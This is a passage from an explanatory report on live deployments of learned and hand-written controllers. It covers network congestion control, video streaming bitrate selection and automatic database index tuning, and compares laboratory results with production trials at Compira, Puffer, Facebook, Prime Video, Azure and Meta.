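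The gains were largest on slow connections. In one of the Latin American countries, video bitrate at the 25th percentile rose by 144%, while the higher percentiles did not change. In the PlayStation and Middle Eastern tests, the two controllers had nearly the same throughput from the 75th percentile upward. An operator whose customers mostly have good connections would therefore have less reason to buy such a system.

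Every improvement depended on what the customer asked for. One car manufacturer wanted low delay for live video from vehicles. In its pilot, median round-trip time fell from 228 to 70 milliseconds, but median throughput also fell, by 32%.

These comparisons ran on live traffic for weeks, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation. But some compared only one server with another, so a difference between the machines could affect the result. Another weakness is specific to congestion control. If viewers served by the two controllers share a mobile network, the new controller may gain partly by taking capacity from the old one, and the measured improvement then includes both the new controller's gain and the old one's loss.

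The TikTok case is a partial check on this. The company delivering the videos kept improving on TikTok's quality score after it had moved entirely to Compira's system and had no BBR servers left to take capacity from. But the score compared it with other delivery companies in the country, whose traffic may have shared the same networks and lost capacity to it.

### What happened to the company

The paper's six authors all worked at Compira, so the only detailed account of the system comes from the company that sold it. *Compira Labs*, an entry in the start-up directory startupim, lists four staff and $2.7 million raised, and records that the company stopped operating in July 2025, two months after the paper appeared.

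The directory gives no reason for the closure. A company that small can close for lack of money even if its product works, so the closure does not show that customers had rejected the controller. The paper shows that each sale took effort, because Compira had to work out with every new type of customer what to optimize, and sometimes lacked the data to optimize it directly. TikTok's quality scores, for example, arrived only once a day, so the engineers built a substitute from throughput and RTT.

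Servers that still ran the software after the closure would, by design, have kept using their last settings. They would still have adjusted their sending rate from moment to moment, but nothing would have retuned those settings as networks changed.

### Fitting a neural policy into a network card

Inside a data center, a congestion controller has far less time to decide. Network cards there can move data directly between two servers' memories, with a round-trip time of around 10 microseconds. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) therefore allowed their controller about 2 microseconds per decision.

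The team had a reinforcement learning policy that worked well in simulation, but its neural network was too large for the network card's memory. A reduced version took 450 microseconds per decision, and a simpler network took 17. The team then used distillation, recording what a trained network did in many situations and training a set of decision trees to copy it. Decision trees are series of if-else tests, so the card can run them without the arithmetic that neural networks need. With at most ten trees, each no more than four tests deep, a decision took 0.9 microseconds.

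On real network cards, with 64 data flows converging on one server, the simpler neural network delivered 31% of the link's capacity and lost about 60,000 packets per flow. The decision trees delivered 86% and lost fewer than two packets per flow. In a simulator that gave both the same decision time, they performed almost identically. So the neural network had learned a good policy but made its decisions too slowly.

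Fuhrer and colleagues then tested the trees on a live cluster of 64 servers against DCQCN, a hand-written controller common in data centers, and their own version of Google's Swift. When many servers sent data to one, DCQCN delivered slightly more of it, but the learned controller had much lower delay. When every server sent data to every other, the learned controller beat DCQCN on both measures. In most tests with packet loss, it lost fewer packets than either of the other two, and in the rest it lost no more than either.

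"Live" here means on real hardware. The cards were production models, but the traffic came from standard benchmarks, not customers, and each throughput and delay test on the 64-server cluster lasted 60 seconds. The tests show that a learned policy can meet the time limit, but not how it would behave over months of mixed traffic.

Fuhrer and colleagues wrote that limits on memory and computing time partly explained why no learned congestion control was then in production. Compira's account of six years in operation contradicts this general claim, though it may have been true of data-center network cards. Compira avoided these limits by using a short formula for fast decisions and running the slower learning in the cloud.

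### Sharing with Cubic and with each other

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, compared learned and hand-written controllers at the University of Sussex. They measured 6,270 data flows over 404 hours on emulated networks. Three of the controllers use RL: Orca, which adjusts Cubic's decisions; Sage, which learned from recordings of existing algorithms; and Astraea, whose training reward includes fairness. They also tested Cubic, BBRv3 and the original academic version of Vivace.

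The results depend heavily on the size of the buffer at the shared link. A natural yardstick for buffer size is the link's capacity multiplied by the RTT, which is the amount of data in transit when the link is just full. For 100 Mbps and 40 milliseconds, this is 500 kilobytes. The table shows what happened when each controller shared a 100 Mbps link with one Cubic flow.

| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 times the yardstick | Buffer of 4 times the yardstick |
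|---|---|---|
| Orca | Takes most of the link | Cubic usually gets more |
| Sage | Often takes more than Cubic, with large variation | Cubic gets most of the link |
| Astraea | Fairly even split at most RTTs | Cubic takes over, except at short RTTs |
| Vivace | Cubic gets substantially more | Cubic gets substantially more |
| BBRv3 | Takes most of the link | More even at long RTTs |

When several Cubic flows shared a link with a small buffer, a single Orca flow got close to 100 times as much throughput as the average Cubic flow. This is the harm to strangers described earlier. Sage or Vivace could instead harm the company that installs it, because on a network full of Cubic traffic the company's own customers could get less throughput than before.

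Senders running the same learned controller did not always share bandwidth fairly either. When the buffer equaled the bandwidth-delay product, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. Astraea was much fairer than Orca, and often fairer than Cubic, which suggests that including fairness in the reward works. But it became less fair when both flows had round-trip times above the range it had trained on. With four flows at a round-trip time of 200 milliseconds, the first to start kept far more than its share.

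Mazilu and colleagues also found a likely reason why Astraea had looked even better in its designers' tests. The published configuration files turned on fair queuing, in which the link itself divides its capacity among the flows, so a controller can look fair whatever it has learned.

In another test, the team changed the link's capacity and RTT at random every ten seconds. Cubic made the best use of the link, BBRv3 came close, and all three RL controllers did much worse. Orca and Astraea use the lowest RTT measured so far as a baseline, so when the route became longer, they treated the extra delay as congestion and slowed down. But when the team randomly dropped up to 5% of packets, Cubic treated the losses as congestion and its rate fell, while the RL controllers maintained theirs.

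These results do not come from tests of Compira's system, which had different limits, brakes and settings from the academic Vivace. Unfairness alone also cannot explain why operators avoid learned controllers, because BBRv3 was also very unfair to Cubic, yet Mazilu and colleagues count BBRv3 among the widely deployed algorithms.

The hand-written controllers were easier to diagnose, however. When BBRv3's sending rate collapsed under random loss, the researchers could point to a 2% loss threshold in its design. They could offer only a plausible explanation for some of Orca's behavior, because its decisions come from a neural network. An engineer who gets a complaint from another network can change a threshold the same day, but may have to retrain and retest a neural policy. Formal verification might rule out some failures in advance.

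### Problems that any new controller meets

Meta's deployment of a hand-written controller shows that much of the difficulty of changing congestion control has nothing to do with learning. In 2018 the company began replacing Cubic with Data Center TCP (DCTCP) for traffic within each of its data-center regions. Dhamija, Madhavan and colleagues, who describe the work in *A large-scale deployment of DCTCP* (2024), expected a smooth transition because researchers had published the design eight years earlier, Linux had included it for four years, and most hardware supported it.

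With DCTCP, a switch marks packets when its queue passes a threshold, and the sender slows down in proportion to the share of marked packets. The sender halves the amount of data it keeps in transit if the switch keeps marking every packet, and cuts it by a quarter if the switch keeps marking half of them. An engineer can work out what should happen in any situation, which helped when things went wrong.

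DCTCP had to share switches with Cubic, which Meta kept for traffic between distant regions. This was a problem because Cubic tends to fill a queue, while DCTCP is designed to keep it short. Many switches had too few queues to separate the two, so the engineers settled on thresholds that were not ideal for either. Connections already open could not change controller, and some lasted for days. To speed up the transition, Meta used a disaster-recovery tool to move traffic out of a region temporarily. Each time, about half of the connections came back using DCTCP.

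Other problems came from equipment that had worked well enough with Cubic:

- One model of network card waited for ten packets, or for a millisecond, before delivering data. DCTCP keeps less data in transit, so some flows rarely reached ten packets. In a test, one flow got 91% of the link and another got 2%.
- A bug in older versions of Linux could stall a connection for 40 milliseconds when it had only one packet in transit.
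- A new type of switch accepted any threshold but rounded it down to one of a few fixed values. In the paper's example, a setting of 120 kilobytes would act as 100.

During the first regional rollout, database programs began to time out while opening connections, even though packet loss had fallen and the usual measures of network health looked good. The server's first reply to each connection request lacked the label that identifies DCTCP traffic, so switches treated it as Cubic traffic and dropped it when DCTCP packets had filled the queue. Meta's engineers fixed this by giving each server its own queue at the switch. The problem affected only the few packets that open connections, so an average would have hidden it.

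Hand-written code can also fail in rare conditions for years without anyone noticing. Engineers at Cloudflare, which runs a large content-delivery network, investigated a test that failed 61% of the time. They traced the failures to a bug in how Cubic recovers from heavy loss early in a connection. They note that most tests never reach this situation and throughput dashboards do not show such bugs.

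Meta rolled out DCTCP region by region over four months, and retransmissions fell by around 75%. The engineers compared the converted regions with the others to check that DCTCP was the cause. Later they turned it off in one region for a few hours, and retransmissions rose to 4.5 times their previous level while throughput fell by about 10%. Few of the cooling operators published a check this direct.

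Dhamija and colleagues advise researchers to design controllers that are simple, tolerate imperfect settings and have good fallbacks. They also report that other teams blamed the network for any slowdown after the change, whether or not it was at fault, and that a deployment's success could depend on being able to show the cause.

A learned controller would have run on the same switches, cards and long-lived connections, and engineers would have had to consider its policy as another possible cause of every fault. To justify that extra work, it would have had to improve on a simple rule that had already removed most of the retransmissions. Meta had the engineers and monitoring tools to attempt this, and by 2024 its network team was working on better congestion control. Dhamija and colleagues describe that work as adding delay signals and having receivers help set the sending rate, and do not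 mention RL.

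## Why did live trials overturn laboratory results in video streaming?

Learned video controllers did best in tests that replayed recordings of network speeds. Real connections exposed viewers to conditions that the recordings lacked, and random variation between viewers was often larger than the gains researchers had reported. Much of the evidence comes from Puffer, a free television website that Stanford University runs to test such controllers on the public.

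### Choosing the next few seconds of video

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and compresses each chunk into several versions of different sizes. Adaptive bitrate selection (ABR) chooses which version of each chunk to send, while congestion control sets how fast the server sends it. Puffer's chunks last two seconds and come in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. The viewer's device stores chunks in a buffer before playing them, and the picture stalls if the buffer runs empty.

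Suppose a connection carries 4 megabits per second. A two-second chunk of the best version contains 11 megabits, so it takes 2.75 seconds to arrive. The buffer shrinks by 0.75 seconds each time, and 15 seconds of stored video is gone after 20 chunks. A smaller version would arrive sooner but look worse. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, the main report on Puffer, express the trade-off as a score for each chunk:

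Q − λ |Q − Q<sub>prev</sub>| − μ max(T − B, 0)

Q is the chunk's picture quality in decibels, Q<sub>prev</sub> is the previous chunk's quality, T is the time the chunk takes to arrive, and B is the number of seconds of video in the buffer. The second term penalizes visible changes in quality, and the third penalizes stalling. With the settings used, λ = 1 and μ = 100, a stall of a hundredth of a second lowers the score by the equivalent of one decibel of quality.

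The controller has every value in this formula except T. The simplest solution is to ignore T. BBA, a buffer-based rule, requests small chunks when the buffer is low and larger ones as it fills. *Using the Buffer to Avoid Rebuffers* (2014) describes trials of an early version at a large streaming service, where its designers had to smooth its choices because it changed quality too often. Another approach, model predictive control (MPC), estimates the connection's speed from the last five chunks and plans several chunks ahead. RobustMPC is a more cautious version.

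In 2017, Hongzi Mao, Ravi Netravali and Mohammad Alizadeh published Pensieve, which replaced the fixed rule for choosing video bitrate with a neural network. They trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed recorded network speeds. Yan and colleagues write that Pensieve beat the earlier algorithms BBA, MPC and RobustMPC in tests on emulated and real networks, with reported benefits of 12 to 25%.

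### The Puffer trial

Puffer streams six broadcast channels to anyone in the United States who signs up. The site assigns each session to a controller at random, and viewers do not know which one they have. Between January 2019 and February 2020, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison ran for about eight months of that period and split 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing, among five controllers.

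| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality | Average time on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA, the buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 32.1 minutes |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 30.8 minutes |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 31.0 minutes |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 31.6 minutes |
| Fugu, the Puffer team's own | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 33.6 minutes |

Only Fugu beat the buffer rule on both stalls and picture quality. RobustMPC stalled least but had the worst picture quality. Pensieve stalled less than the buffer rule, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture quality was clearly worse than the buffer rule's.

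The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve, which is designed to achieve a high bitrate, whereas the table reports how closely the picture matches the original. The other four controllers received that measure for every version of each upcoming chunk. Yan and colleagues could not adapt Pensieve to use it, but they asked its designers for advice, trained six versions, and used the one that performed best in manual tests.

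The Puffer team also ran the controllers in an emulator like the one in the Pensieve paper, replaying speeds that the US communications regulator had recorded on home connections. Pensieve stalled least in the emulator. Speeds on Puffer were distributed quite differently, which is a case of distribution shift. But when the team retrained Pensieve on speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers and tested it for a month, it improved but was still significantly worse than both the buffer rule and Fugu. Even these recordings, like the old cooling controllers' logs, do not show what would have happened after a different choice, such as a larger chunk.

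### How much viewing does it take to see a 1% gain?

Stalls are rare and very unevenly distributed. Only 4% of the streams in the main comparison had any, and slow connections accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. Such data is called heavy-tailed, because a few extreme cases make up much of the total. At a stall rate of 0.15%, for example, 1,000 hours of viewing contain 90 minutes of stalling. One more viewer with a terrible connection, whose stalls added up to 20 minutes, would raise the rate by 22% and make whichever controller happened to serve that viewer look much worse.

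Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about 2 stream-years (years of viewing time) to reliably distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. Random error in an average normally shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting a difference of d percent should take roughly

2 × (15 / d)<sup>2</sup> stream-years.

This formula extrapolates from their one figure, but it fits their finding that a year of data for each controller is not quite enough to detect a 20% improvement in stalls. The formula gives 18 stream-years for a 5% difference and 450 for a 1% difference.

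Puffer was streaming about 60 stream-years of video a year, so it would need 15 years to collect 450 stream-years for each of two controllers. Yan and colleagues estimate that YouTube has more than 60 million streams running at any time, so it would need about eight minutes, though a sensible test would run longer to cover different times of day. A large service can therefore test whether a learned controller is 1% better, but a small one can't practically do so. The formula also suggests why earlier results were unreliable. Researchers had reported benefits of 3 to 25% from replayed recordings or live tests lasting hours or days.

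### Why Fugu did better

Fugu uses the same planning method and scoring formula as MPC but a different forecast. In Fugu, a small neural network estimates how long each version of a chunk would take to arrive, based on the chunk's size, how long recent chunks took, and the server's own measurements of the connection. Because only the forecast differs, comparing the two isolates the value of the learned part unusually well. MPC stalled for 0.22% of the time and Fugu for 0.13%.

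A forecast of T is also much easier to learn than a whole policy, because the true value of T is known a few seconds later, when the chunk arrives. Puffer's traffic produced over 2 million such examples a day. With RL, the heavy tails mean it could take years of viewing to see whether one small change in the policy helped, so developers train such policies in simulators.

Fugu's network estimates a probability for each range of arrival times instead of a single time. Suppose the buffer contains four seconds of video, and the best version of the next chunk will probably take two seconds to arrive but has a 5% chance of taking six. A single best guess of two seconds implies no stall, but the 5% chance of a two-second stall makes the average stall 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 seconds. That subtracts 10 points in the scoring formula, far more than a slightly better picture adds. When the team ran a version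 of Fugu that used only the single best guess, it stalled five times as much.

Training on live data mattered just as much. A version of Fugu trained on emulated connections did worse on Puffer than every other controller, and Yan and colleagues call its performance "horrible". They also retrained the live version every day but found no benefit, since versions up to 11 months old did just as well.

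Viewers with Fugu stayed on the site 5 to 9% longer on average, but the whole difference came from sessions of more than three hours, and the researchers do not fully understand it. All the data came from one university server, so the trial could not show whether Fugu would work elsewhere without retraining.

### Facebook's three-number rule

Pensieve's lead designer also helped test RL at Facebook. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe ABRL, a system they trained in a simulator on more than 100,000 recordings from Facebook's viewers. To reduce noise, they replayed each recording several times and compared each run with the average for that recording, so that a policy got no credit for a fast connection.

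They then decided not to deploy the neural network. Its choices turned out to be roughly linear, so they fitted a simple formula to them,

target bitrate = a x + b o + c

where x is the predicted speed of the connection and o is the amount of video in the buffer. The player picks the best version below the target. Engineers can read this rule, check it, and see what would happen if they changed one of the three constants.

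In simulation, translating the neural network into a linear rule made the average stall rate 0.8% worse and the 95th percentile 8.9% worse. The decline was therefore largest for viewers with the worst connections, but Facebook accepted it in exchange for a rule its engineers could understand. A linear rule trained directly performed worse and failed to beat Facebook's existing heuristic, so the neural network had been useful as a step toward the simpler rule.

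Facebook compared the three-number rule with its existing one for a week, in more than 30 million sessions worldwide. Average bitrate rose by 1.6% and stalls fell by 0.4%. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The rise in bitrate was statistically clear on every day of the test, but Yan and colleagues describe the overall fall in stalls as within the noise. By the rough formula above, detecting a 0.4% difference takes about 2,800 stream-years of data for each rule. If the sessions were split evenly, they would have had to average more than an hour and a half to provide that much.

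Mao and colleagues planned further work on ABRL but do not say whether the rule stayed in service after the test week, so the trial was successful but is not evidence of lasting adoption. They also concede that a more conventional search method was then more practical than RL for tuning a simple rule with the same inputs as the old one. They expected RL to be more useful once the controller could use information that engineers cannot easily build into a heuristic, such as the viewer's region or the video's content.

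### Gelato's success on Puffer and failure elsewhere

A later RL controller did beat the buffer rule on Puffer. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, argue that earlier policies had been trained too little on bad connections, because recordings of them are scarce. In two months of Puffer data, fewer than 6.5% of streams had an average speed below the bitrate of the highest-quality version. On the rest, a controller could nearly always choose that version and would learn nothing from doing so.

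The Plume method sorts recordings into groups with similar characteristics and, in its simpler form, picks each group equally often during training. The researchers used it to train Gelato, a new neural-network controller, and ran Gelato on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. Over that year, Gelato and the controllers they compared it with streamed 58.9 years of video to more than 200,000 viewers. Gelato stalled 81% less than the buffer rule and 78% less than a February 2019 version of Fugu, and its picture quality was better than either's. A version trained on randomly chosen recordings also did well, but the version trained on balanced recordings stalled less than half as much.

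So RL in a simulator can produce a controller that works on live traffic, at least if the traffic is like the recordings. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) tested other traffic in *Into the Wild*. They put copies of the Puffer software on servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai, and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch. On this traffic, both versions of Gelato stalled more than three times as much as Fugu. The buffer rule, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu but gave a worse picture.

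This test was small, with 510 hours of viewing, only 20 of them in Mumbai. Going by Puffer's figures, a test of this size can detect a tripling of stalls but can't establish that Fugu and the buffer rule are equal. Participants watched for less than three minutes on average, so the results may also depend heavily on how each controller behaves while the buffer first fills.

Hoffman and colleagues also suspect that Puffer's audience has changed because people with poor connections gave up on the site. The 2019 version of Fugu, which was never retrained, stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019. Faster home connections could explain part of that drop. Either way, Puffer's current viewers are easier to serve than its first ones, and a controller that does well there has encountered fewer difficult connections than one would expect from the size of the trial.

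The whole test cost about $500, yet researchers still rely on recordings. *ReForge* (2026), which uses language models to revise ABR rules, reports that its rules beat RobustMPC and Pensieve in a real video player running on 27 recorded connections, without live viewers. Running the player this way checks whether the simulator's results hold in real software, but not whether the recordings resemble future viewers' connections.

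### What large services put into production

Amazon's Prime Video tested a controller with no learned part. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SODA*, a team from Amazon and two universities, designed it for live sports and other broadcasts, where the player can store at most 20 seconds of video. SODA adds up a cost for poor picture quality, a cost for changes in quality, and a cost for letting the buffer drift from a target level. The buffer cost is

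(x̄ − x)<sup>2</sup> below the target and ε (x − x̄)<sup>2</sup> above it,

where x is the buffer level, x̄ is the target, and ε is a small number. The cost rises well before the buffer is empty, so the controller becomes cautious early and a wrong forecast does less damage. Chen and colleagues proved that the result stays within a small factor of the best possible score.

A randomized test compared SODA with Prime Video's own finely tuned controller for more than a week in over ten countries. On set-top boxes, quality changes fell by 88.8% and people watched for 5.9% longer. In web browsers, stalls fell by 53%. SODA's sessions totaled more than 50,000 hours, so these differences are very unlikely to be chance. They are much larger than Facebook's, but this does not show that hand-written controllers such as SODA are better than learned ones in general, because Facebook's web viewers mostly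 had good connections and the two services started from different rules.

Chen and colleagues also give reasons for avoiding a learned controller. Such controllers work best when trained on the exact bitrates, chunk lengths and networks they will be used with, and keeping them up to date is a lot of work for a service whose devices and networks keep changing. In a laboratory comparison, an RL controller changed quality 86% more often than SODA, and the team could not work out why. Fixing it would have required retraining, whereas an engineer can make SODA switch less by raising one weight. The team also rates Fugu poorly on ease of deployment because its planning takes too much computation for cheap devices. Fugu's success on Puffer depended on running on the server.

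Two more recent systems use machine learning in production to adjust an existing controller. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes LingXi, which runs at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service with about 400 million daily users. A neural network predicts how likely each viewer is to leave after a stall, and LingXi uses the prediction to make the existing ABR algorithm more or less conservative for that viewer. In a live test on 8% of traffic, stall time fell by 1.3% and viewing time rose by 0.15%. For viewers with slow connections, stall time fell by about 15%.

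The overall gains are small partly because there was little left to improve. More than 90% of Kuaishou's users have no stalls on a typical day. In an earlier five-day test, Jia and colleagues compared three versions of the ABR algorithm with different priorities and found that they differed by about 0.5% in quality and 2% in stalls, with no significant difference in watch time. An operator in this position has little reason to replace a working controller, even with a better one.

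Prime Video uses machine learning to choose settings for different devices. *Predict, Prune, Play* (Sharma, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2026) compared 84 combinations of settings in a randomized trial of more than 750 million sessions. Devices respond very differently, and *AZEEM* (2026), the team's conference slides, reports that downloading three pieces of video at once instead of one cut the share of sessions with a stall from 3.3% to 2.6% on one device but raised it from 7.8% to 13.9% on another. Even a trial this large gives noisy results for individual devices, because each type gets only a small share of the traffic. After 10,000 sessions on one type of set-top box, the margins of error for two settings still overlapped.

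The AZEEM system tries a few settings on a new device and uses a neural network to predict how the others would perform, based on similar devices. It then passes a short list of settings (five, for example) to software that keeps comparing them on live traffic and sends more viewers to whichever is doing best. The learned part works slowly in the background, like Compira's cloud tuner for congestion control, and does not choose individual video chunks. On part of Prime Video's traffic, AZEEM improved an overall quality score by an average of 2.7% (2.2% according to the slides) compared with the company's previous automatic tuner.

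AZEEM recommends several settings because live trial results also become outdated. On one device, the best setting that a conventional search found in January 2025 did much worse in February than settings it had beaten the month before.

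## Why did automatic index tuning spread while a database-tuning company closed?

Cloud providers added automatic index tuning to databases that customers were already renting, and their software could test each new index on the customer's own queries. OtterTune, a start-up that used machine learning to tune other companies' databases, had to sell its service separately. It closed in June 2024, and one of its founders says the company's biggest problem was commercial, not technical.

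### Indexes, query plans and settings

An index lets a database find a few rows without reading the whole table, but it adds work to every write. Building one on a large table also requires a lot of disk reads and writes.

Before a database runs a query, a component called the optimizer chooses a query plan, the sequence of steps that will produce the answer. It estimates how much work several plans would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate. A new index gives it more plans to choose from, and sometimes it then picks a worse one. For instance, it may choose a nested-loop join, in which the database takes each row from one table and searches another table for matches. This is fast for ten rows, but if the optimizer estimates ten and there are a million, the database performs a million searches, and the query may take far longer than it did without the index.

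Databases also have configuration settings, or knobs, such as how much memory to use for caching. In IBM's *Database Deep Dives with Andy Pavlo*, an interview from about 2021, the Carnegie Mellon professor and OtterTune co-founder says that the number of knobs rose sevenfold in MySQL and fivefold in Postgres over 20 years. An index belongs to one table, but a knob can affect every query in the database. The best value for one knob often depends on the others, and some changes take effect only after a restart.

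### How Microsoft checks a new index

Azure SQL Database is a cloud version of Microsoft's SQL Server. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic et al., 2019) reported that the product's indexing service made recommendations for every database and applied them automatically for "a large fraction" of databases. By then, the service had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

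The automatic process has four steps:

1. The service looks for queries that an index would have helped and estimates the benefit. In 2018 it needed at least nine hours of data, according to SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database*. It makes no recommendation if the table is larger than 10 gigabytes or if the index would leave the database more than 90% full.
2. It waits until the processor and disks are lightly loaded, then builds the index. Once it has started, it does not stop, even if traffic rises.
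3. It compares the performance of the affected queries before and after the change. This takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run.
4. It keeps the index if performance has clearly improved. Otherwise it reverts the change.

*What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?*, by database consultant Brent Ozar, describes an independent test. Ozar ran 20 queries at a time against a database that had almost no indexes, and the tuning service recommended three. It waited for hours to create them while the machine was fully loaded, and the first index appeared about half an hour after Ozar stopped the queries. When he restarted them, two of the three indexes passed validation within about six hours, even though at least one of those two had slowed a query. Ozar liked the service's caution and wrote that it does "a way better job of validating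 its changes than most DBAs" (database administrators).

This is still only a before-and-after comparison, like Google's measurements of its cooling system. Measuring the resources each query uses helps, because a busier day does not by itself make each query use more. But the data may grow or the application may change during the test. A job that runs once a month may not run during the 72 hours, and as of 2018 the service did not review an index again after it had passed.

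Automatic mode is safer than advisory mode in one respect. In advisory mode, customers can copy a recommended command and run it themselves, but Microsoft then does not automatically compare the results or revert the change. SQLPerformance reports that the service checks the result as usual if customers approve the recommendation through Azure's website.

### Why one index in nine did not last

The service had to revert about 11% of the indexes it created because they made queries slower, according to the 2019 paper, as cited in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025).

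Index tuning software usually uses the optimizer to estimate how much work a query would take if a certain index existed. This avoids building the index, but the estimate can be wrong. Wu and colleagues at Microsoft tuned 724 queries from benchmarks and real databases, one at a time. Total running time fell from 5.4 hours to 2.9, but 46 queries, or 6%, became slower. On one of the real databases, 4 of the 21 queries slowed down and total running time rose by 17%. An administrator of that database would have good reason to distrust the tuner despite its good average.

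Most of the serious slowdowns involved an expensive nested-loop join the optimizer had not used before. The team wrote a fairly simple check for such joins, using row counts the database recorded when it ran the old plan. The check caught slowdowns considerably better than existing machine-learned detectors, which often did poorly on databases they had not trained on. It could reduce reverts, but Wu and colleagues do not report that Azure has adopted it.

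A rate of 11% would be alarming for irreversible changes, but it is more acceptable for indexes because the service can delete them, though queries may run slowly until it does.

### A revert in numbers

Virtual-DBA, a database consultancy, published an example from July 2025 in which the service added an index to a client's reporting database and removed it about ten hours later. The service's report showed that Azure's combined measure of processor, memory and disk use had risen by 3.89% for the whole workload and by 108.15% for the affected queries.

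The two figures are compatible if the affected queries were a small part of the total. Suppose the workload's total was 100 units before the change and only the affected queries changed. The total then rose by 3.89 units. If this was a 108.15% increase for the affected queries, they accounted for about 3.6 units before (3.89 / 1.0815) and about 7.5 afterward.

The consultants first assumed that the index was useful but too large, and that compressing it would solve the problem. They wanted to examine the affected query, but the report did not identify it, so they searched the database's history for resource-intensive operations on the same table during those ten hours. The most intensive was a bulk-load command, which had run 712 times. The database had to update the new index on every load, and compressing the index would have added more work.

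The service had no good way to predict this slowdown. SQLPerformance, citing a Microsoft product manager, reported in 2018 that the service could not estimate how much an index would slow writes before building it. The revert worked, but the client still had ten hours of slower loading. The lack of an explanation also made the event harder to learn from, a complaint Brent Ozar had made about his own test. Virtual-DBA calls the product Azure SQL Managed Instance, but Microsoft says that product cannot create indexes automatically, so the database was probably on Azure SQL Database.

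### What Microsoft turns on by default

By default, Azure SQL Database automatically returns to an earlier query plan when a new one is slower, but it does not automatically create or drop indexes.

Microsoft had intended to go further. In January 2018 it began turning on automatic tuning for existing databases after notifying their administrators. SQLPerformance expected index management to be on by default for new databases soon. Microsoft's current documentation does not explain why index creation is now off by default. In Microsoft Fabric, a newer data platform, the SQL database creates indexes automatically by default.

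A default applies to customers who never made a choice, so it gives some indication of which changes a provider is willing to take responsibility for. Returning to an earlier query plan restores one the database has already used. A new index takes up storage that the customer pays for, slows down writes, and changes a structure that the customer's own tools may manage. Dropping an index can be riskier still, because the service counts an index as unused after 90 days without use, and a company might need one only for its annual report. On its Premium and Business Critical tiers, Microsoft automatically drops duplicate indexes but never unused ones.

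Fabric's different default shows, however, that Microsoft does not consider automatic index creation too dangerous in general. The company may have fewer established customers to disturb on Fabric.

### Returning to a plan that worked

The option that Azure turns on by default has little to do with machine learning. *Query plan regressions got you down?* (theSQLSith, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, explains how the option detects a slower plan. The original method compared the average processor time of the two plans and acted only if the difference exceeded three standard deviations. If the old plan averages 100 milliseconds and the new one 200, with a standard deviation of 60 for both, the difference is 100 milliseconds and the threshold is 180, so the method misses a plan that uses twice as much processor time.

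The newer method is Welch's t-test, a standard statistical test that divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (x̄<sub>new</sub> − x̄<sub>old</sub>) / √(s<sub>new</sub>² / n<sub>new</sub> + s<sub>old</sub>² / n<sub>old</sub>)

Here x̄ is a plan's average time, s is its standard deviation, and n is the number of times it has run. With 16 runs of each plan, the example gives t = 100 / √(225 + 225), or about 4.7, a value very unlikely to arise by chance. The test can start after three runs of the new plan, compared with 15 for the old method, and continues with more runs if the result is unclear.

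Both methods can miss slow runs because they use only runs that have finished. If a new plan answers some requests in milliseconds but takes minutes for others, the fast runs finish first, and the software may classify the plan as fine while the slow ones are still overloading the server. Engineers can schedule another check five minutes after a plan change, but on Azure they have to turn this on separately for each query.

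Plan correction chooses only among plans that the database has already used. Researchers have also built learned optimizers, such as Bao and Neo, that influence how the database joins tables. These could find a faster plan that the ordinary optimizer would never have picked, but an operator would have no record of how the new plan performs.

### When a deployment tool deletes the indexes

Some customers' own deployment tools have deleted good indexes that the tuning service created. Brent Ozar's *Oops, I Lost My Indexes in Azure SQL DB* describes a company that had used automatic indexing successfully for months. When the company released a new version of its application, its deployment tool compared the live database with the structure recorded in the source code and deleted the indexes that were not in that record.

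Both programs worked correctly. The tool was meant to make the database match the record, and nobody had arranged for the automatic indexes to be added to that record. Ozar advised the company to restore a backup from before the release as a separate database and copy the index definitions from it. To prevent a repeat, he recommends configuring the tool never to delete indexes. The company could instead build a process that copies Azure's changes into the source code, but Ozar admits that he has never bothered to build one.

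Readers who commented on Brent Ozar's earlier test raised similar problems, none of which a better model would solve. One wanted to use automatic indexing but expected the next deployment to delete the new indexes. Another said that some companies require approval for every change to a production database, and that a software vendor may refuse to support a database with unfamiliar indexes. Engineers may also be unable to reproduce a slowdown if the live database has indexes that the test database lacks.

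### Testing without disturbing the customer

Oracle and Meta also manage indexes automatically, and their engineers have published detailed accounts. Their systems differ from Microsoft's mainly in where they test a new index.

*Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (Chakkappen, Kunjibettu et al., 2025) describes a task that runs every 15 minutes on the live database. It tests new indexes on recent queries while keeping those indexes hidden from the customer's own traffic. If an index speeds up one query enough, the task makes the index visible to all queries. If another query then slows down, Oracle keeps the index and makes that query use its old plan. This improved performance by 15% on one customer's workload.

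Oracle's software also skips staging tables, which hold incoming data temporarily, and tables that receive mostly bulk loads. The table in Virtual-DBA's case apparently fit both descriptions, so this rule would probably have prevented the harmful index.

Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026), in *AIM*, describe the system that Meta uses on thousands of production databases. It builds proposed indexes on a copy of the database before building them on the real one. They set a limit on how much any single query may suffer:

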